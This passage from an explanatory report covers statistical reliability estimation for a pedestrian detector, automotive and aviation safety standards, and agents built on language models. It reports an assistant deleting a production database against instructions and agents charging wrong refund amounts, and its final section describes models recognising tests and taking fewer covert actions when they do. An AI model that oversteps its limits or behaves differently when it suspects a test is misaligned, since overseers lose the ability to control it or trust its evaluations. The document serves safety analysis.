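| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure hides the poor result in fog at dawn or dusk, which rests on only 22 people. An engineer could respond by keeping the car off the road in those conditions or by collecting more images of them. (A missed person in one image is not a crash. The person may be far away or mostly hidden, and the method counts every miss equally.)

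The rule for dividing observations causes trouble when the context is uncertain. Suppose that a detector misses 1% of people in clear weather and 50% in fog, and that the car always puts an 80% chance on clear weather and 20% on fog. If those chances are correct, it misses

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10.8%

of people overall. Since every success and every miss is divided in the same proportions, the estimated miss rate approaches 10.8% for both situations. More data will reduce the stated uncertainty but not the error. A better rule would take account of the outcome, because a miss is much more likely to have happened in fog. By Bayes' theorem, its chance of having happened there is 0.1/0.108, or about 93%, not 20%.

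Herd and colleagues' experiments hardly test this rule. In their simulation of 5,000 cycles, the estimates converged on the true failure rates, but the situation was always known, so no observation had to be divided. In another experiment, they deliberately assigned some clear-weather results to other situations. They concluded that such mistakes mainly make the separate estimates less useful and do not produce false confidence.

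The paper's formulas give a less reassuring answer for rare situations. If just 1% of the 4,242 results from clear days are counted under fog at dawn or dusk, the fog count gains about 28 successes and 15 failures. This wrongly raises the estimated chance of success from 25% to 51% and lowers its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

The method also assumes that outcomes within a situation are independent and that the failure rate stays constant. Several people in one image may all be hard to see for the same reason, so 22 people can amount to far fewer than 22 independent trials. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the method never gives old observations less weight. If a detector missed 1% of 100,000 people and a retrained version then missed 5% of another 10,000, the method would put the miss rate at only about 1.4%.

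Resetting the counts with each release would fix that but would leave rare situations with almost no data. Defining situations more finely makes the shortage worse, since ten features with three values each produce 59,049 combinations. The method also misses situations that nobody defined, as Herd and colleagues point out. In service, it would lack the labels that people had supplied for the BDD100K images. Error-based monitors have the same problem, because nobody labels most of what a car's cameras capture.

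CUBICS is still more informative than a single failure rate. Engineers could partly solve the problem with old observations by resetting only the failure counts after retraining and keeping the records of how often each situation occurs, since retraining does not affect those frequencies. They could then focus new tests on situations that are both common and highly uncertain.

### What the standards require

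ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults, grades each hazard by severity, exposure and how well people can control it, and requires more rigorous development for worse hazards. Developers can use a component's service history as evidence, but Herd and colleagues note that the standard does not prescribe how to do this for a learned component whose performance depends on context. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, also applies after release, so manufacturers need a process for finding new hazardous scenarios in the field and responding to them.

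ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, management of its data, an assurance argument and measures during operation. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full international standard.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that can show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. For the invented detector, one indicator could be the share of the camera's missed pedestrians that radar also misses. UL 4600 does not set an acceptable failure rate, so the manufacturer has to propose and defend one.

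These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. EASA asks for traceable evidence about data, training and verification, a defined operational design domain, and monitoring in service. The guidance applies only to models that stop learning before they enter service. EASA began turning the guidance into formal rules with a proposal in November 2025.

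UN Regulation No. 185 makes a safety case part of the approval process for automated driving in countries that apply it. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service, and report safety problems to the authorities. The United States is not party to the agreement behind the regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. California's power to ban Waymo from its freeways came from the state's permit system.

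The National Academies' 2025 report identifies gaps that more documentation cannot close. Conventional safety standards expect engineers to test a component against a written specification, which many learned components lack, and a low average error does not establish the limits on rare failures that a safety argument needs. A manufacturer can therefore follow every required process and still not know how often its component will fail in a new condition. None of the standards provides a formula for how much of an old service record still counts as evidence after retraining.

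## How far do these methods apply to agents built on language models?

A language-model agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a command line, so that it can act in repeated steps. It may change code or refund a customer without anyone approving each step. Like a driverless car, it acts on the output of a learned component, so a reliability claim about it needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. All three are harder to establish for an agent than for a car.

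### Failures, exposure and the envelope

An agent can fail through its actions as well as its answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Pan and colleagues count unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use as failures even if the agent finishes its task. They also count a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning as a failure, and stopping to ask a person as a success if the agent lacks the information to go on. The rule about reasoning is hard to apply because the steps a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer.

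Exposure can be measured in tasks, hours of work or tool calls, and the choice affects how two versions of an agent compare. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls per task and wrongly deletes a file once in 1,000 tasks, or once in 50,000 calls. A new version makes this mistake equally often per task but needs only 25 calls per task, so it fails once in 25,000 calls. Its failure rate per call is twice as high, although its users lose files no more often than before.

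A car's ODD can list roads, speeds and weather. For an agent, Pan and colleagues list the intended users, the inputs, the tools, the expected changes in context and any hostile conditions. Other people can change several of these without telling the agent's operator, for example by renaming a database field or planting instructions on a web page the agent will read. Many agents also keep notes and permissions from one task to the next, so two copies of the same version may behave differently after a month of use.

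Runtime assurance carries over fairly well to agents built on language models. Pan and colleagues want to restrict an agent's permissions as if it were an untrusted account, with independent checks that the agent can't waive. Such a check could block any deletion unless a recent backup exists, which is much like checking that a vehicle's state is recoverable. But a check can't detect that a $200 refund should have been $20 unless a rule fixes the amount.

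### Five successes in a row

If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Researchers call the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds pass@k. For this agent, pass@5 is 99.999%. This figure is relevant to a programmer who can check five attempts and keep a good one. An airline whose agent issues refunds should look at pass^5 instead, because it needs every attempt to be right.

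Repeated attempts at the same task are usually not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee's programs failed together for the same reason. Suppose one agent has an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt, while a second always completes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. Both succeed on 90% of attempts, but pass^5, the average chance that five attempts at the same task all succeed, is 59% for the first agent and 90% for the second. For five different tasks picked at random, the chance of completing them all is 59% for both agents. The second agent is still easier to manage, because its operator can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else.

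### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues divide agent reliability into four dimensions, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | What it covers | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs go the same way | Agreement between five runs in outcome, in the type and order of actions, and in resources used |
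| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Accuracy with tool faults, altered data formats or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Squared difference between stated confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Violations found and graded by another language model |

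The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

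Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another run. They chose similar types of action each time but varied the order. Most models coped well with tool faults, while some still did noticeably worse when the instructions were merely reworded. The agents' stated confidence became more accurate on average, but on GAIA it did not get better at separating successes from failures. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

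The slow progress in consistency may partly reflect how Rabanser and colleagues measure it. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, the consistency of its outcomes on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent's consistency on a task scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, but only 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that improves from never completing a hard task to completing it in three runs out of five therefore loses almost all its consistency on that task. This could help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason, that larger models can solve a task in more ways.

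The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, is useful for comparing agents but is not a probability of failure. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Their tests are also too small to rule one out. If an agent commits no serious violation in five runs of each of 26 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious violations is about 2.3% per run. If the five runs of a task always go the same way, there are effectively only 26 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 11%.

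### A constant failure rate for long tasks

The simplest model of a long task is again exponential, R(t) = exp(−λt), but *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) defines t as the time a person would need for the task. The agent then has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, as it would if the task were a chain of small steps and any one mistake ruined the whole. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success.

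The model predicts how task length must shrink as the required success rate rises. The length completed 80% of the time, divided by the length completed half the time, should be

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes estimates of both lengths, which it calls time horizons. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of the agents' success rate against the time people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish several times faster than people, so a failure rate per minute of human time is not a rate per minute of agent operation.

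The measured ratios have moved away from 0.32:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original task suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, newer task suite | 11 h 59 min | A little over 1 h | About 0.09 |

*Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) reports METR's estimates that Opus 4.5 completes tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes 50% of the time and tasks of 27 minutes 80% of the time. If the failure rate were constant, the first figure would imply 80% success on 93-minute tasks. The estimates are rough, and METR's release notes for its newer task suite (2026) give an interval of under 2 hours to 21 hours around the 4 hours 49 minutes.

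Part of the gap comes from the shape of the curve. METR fits

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. This curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there force a shallow slope. A shallow slope raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio would then be above 0.22, close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

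Measurements of very long horizons are even less certain. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. It estimated the rest, and found that a fifth of such estimates miss the true length by more than a factor of four. The strongest models also fail too few tasks for METR to tell where the curve drops. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite.

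### What varying difficulty does to the curve

A ratio below 0.32 seems to show that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) drew that conclusion from a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls with time if κ is smaller. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. The result persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate.

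But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord had noted in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose that an agent has a constant failure rate on every task. On half the tasks, its chance of success halves with every 30 minutes of human time, and on the other half it halves with every 10 hours. The results are

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
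|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 63% | 98% | 80% |
| 97 min | 11% | 89% | 50% |

The ratio is 20/97, or about 0.21, even though the failure rate is constant within each task. Failures on the hard tasks lower the average early, and nearly all the successes at greater lengths are on easy tasks. A wider spread of difficulty lowers the ratio further.

In METR's data, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes people is therefore a loose guide to how hard it is for an agent.

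*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however accurate the curve is. Repeated runs add the missing information. If the failure rate were constant, succeeding four times at a one-hour task would be as hard as succeeding once at a four-hour task, so requiring four successes would shorten the 50% horizon fourfold. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, in which this requirement shortened the horizon only 2.3 to 2.4 times on average. Doubling a task's length therefore seems to add more risk than running the same task twice.

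Zhao's own estimates suggest that the average failure rate rises with task length for all five leading models in METR's original data. The newer data are less clear, and the effect disappears for their ten leading models if the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times. The estimates also assume that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, and Zhao's preprint relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics. Zhao leaves open whether agents compound their own mistakes or longer tasks simply get harder for them faster than human time suggests. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations.

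Much useful work needs a success rate of 99% or higher, and the choice of curve affects the estimated horizon most at these rates. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate with the 50% horizon of 289 minutes gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. METR's type of curve, drawn through the 50% and 80% horizons, gives about 7 seconds, and a Weibull curve through the same two points gives 2.5 seconds. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. By the zero-failure bound, supporting a claim of 99% success at a single task length takes about 300 different tasks without a failure, which is more than METR's whole suite.

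### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures matter even at rates far below 1%. A service that handles a million requests a day will have a one-in-a-million failure about once a day, but a test of a few thousand requests will almost certainly miss it.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a small version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They gave tiny language models random inputs from a known distribution and estimated how often the model's top choice for the next token, or piece of text, would be one particular token. Using over four billion samples, they established that the true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested two kinds of estimation method, each limited to about 65,000 samples. One was importance sampling, and the other fitted a simple distribution to the model's internal activity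 on ordinary inputs and calculated how often activity drawn from that distribution would produce the token. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, an agent's worst failures are much harder to describe than one token, and nobody can write down the distribution of its real inputs.

Even if a model never produces a particular harmful output in a test, researchers can often calculate how probable that output was for each query by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The highest of these probabilities, p, usually rises with the number of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that −log p shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

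Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a one in 10¹² chance of producing the output, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10⁹ chance. The exponent has shrunk from 12 to 9, a factor of 0.75. Three more tenfold steps give

9 × 0.75³ ≈ 3.8

so the worst of a million queries would have a chance of about 1 in 6,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is good enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but a factor of ten in either direction would be a large error in a safety case. The forecast also assumes that the queries in service come from the same distribution as those in the test. A new way of attacking the model could break the pattern at once.

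### When a model recognises a test

All these estimates assume that an agent behaves the same in a test as in use. A car's brakes can't detect a test, but a language model can pick up signs of one from its input, such as an implausible company name or an unusually neat dilemma. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro separated them with an AUROC of 0.83, and a group of people reached 0.92. Both found tests of agents easier to recognise than tests of chat. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from its automated audits. That figure leaves out any cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Models have become much more capable since then, so these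 results may well understate current models' ability to recognise tests.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the model's written reasoning more often mentioned being tested, and when the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if the reasoning mentioned a test. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

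An agent's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the zero-failure bound. By the usual calculation, 3,000 clean runs put the failure rate below 0.1%. If the agent recognises 90% of those runs as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 300 provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the bound rises to 1%. If it recognises every test, there is no bound, and more tests of the same kind won't provide one. By contrast, engineers can add an untested condition such as snow to the test set once they know about it.

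More realistic tests help, and developers can build them from recorded real tasks. Records of actual use avoid the problem more directly, but someone has to review a random sample of them. A review of 3,000 tasks will usually miss a harmful action that occurs once in 100,000 tasks.
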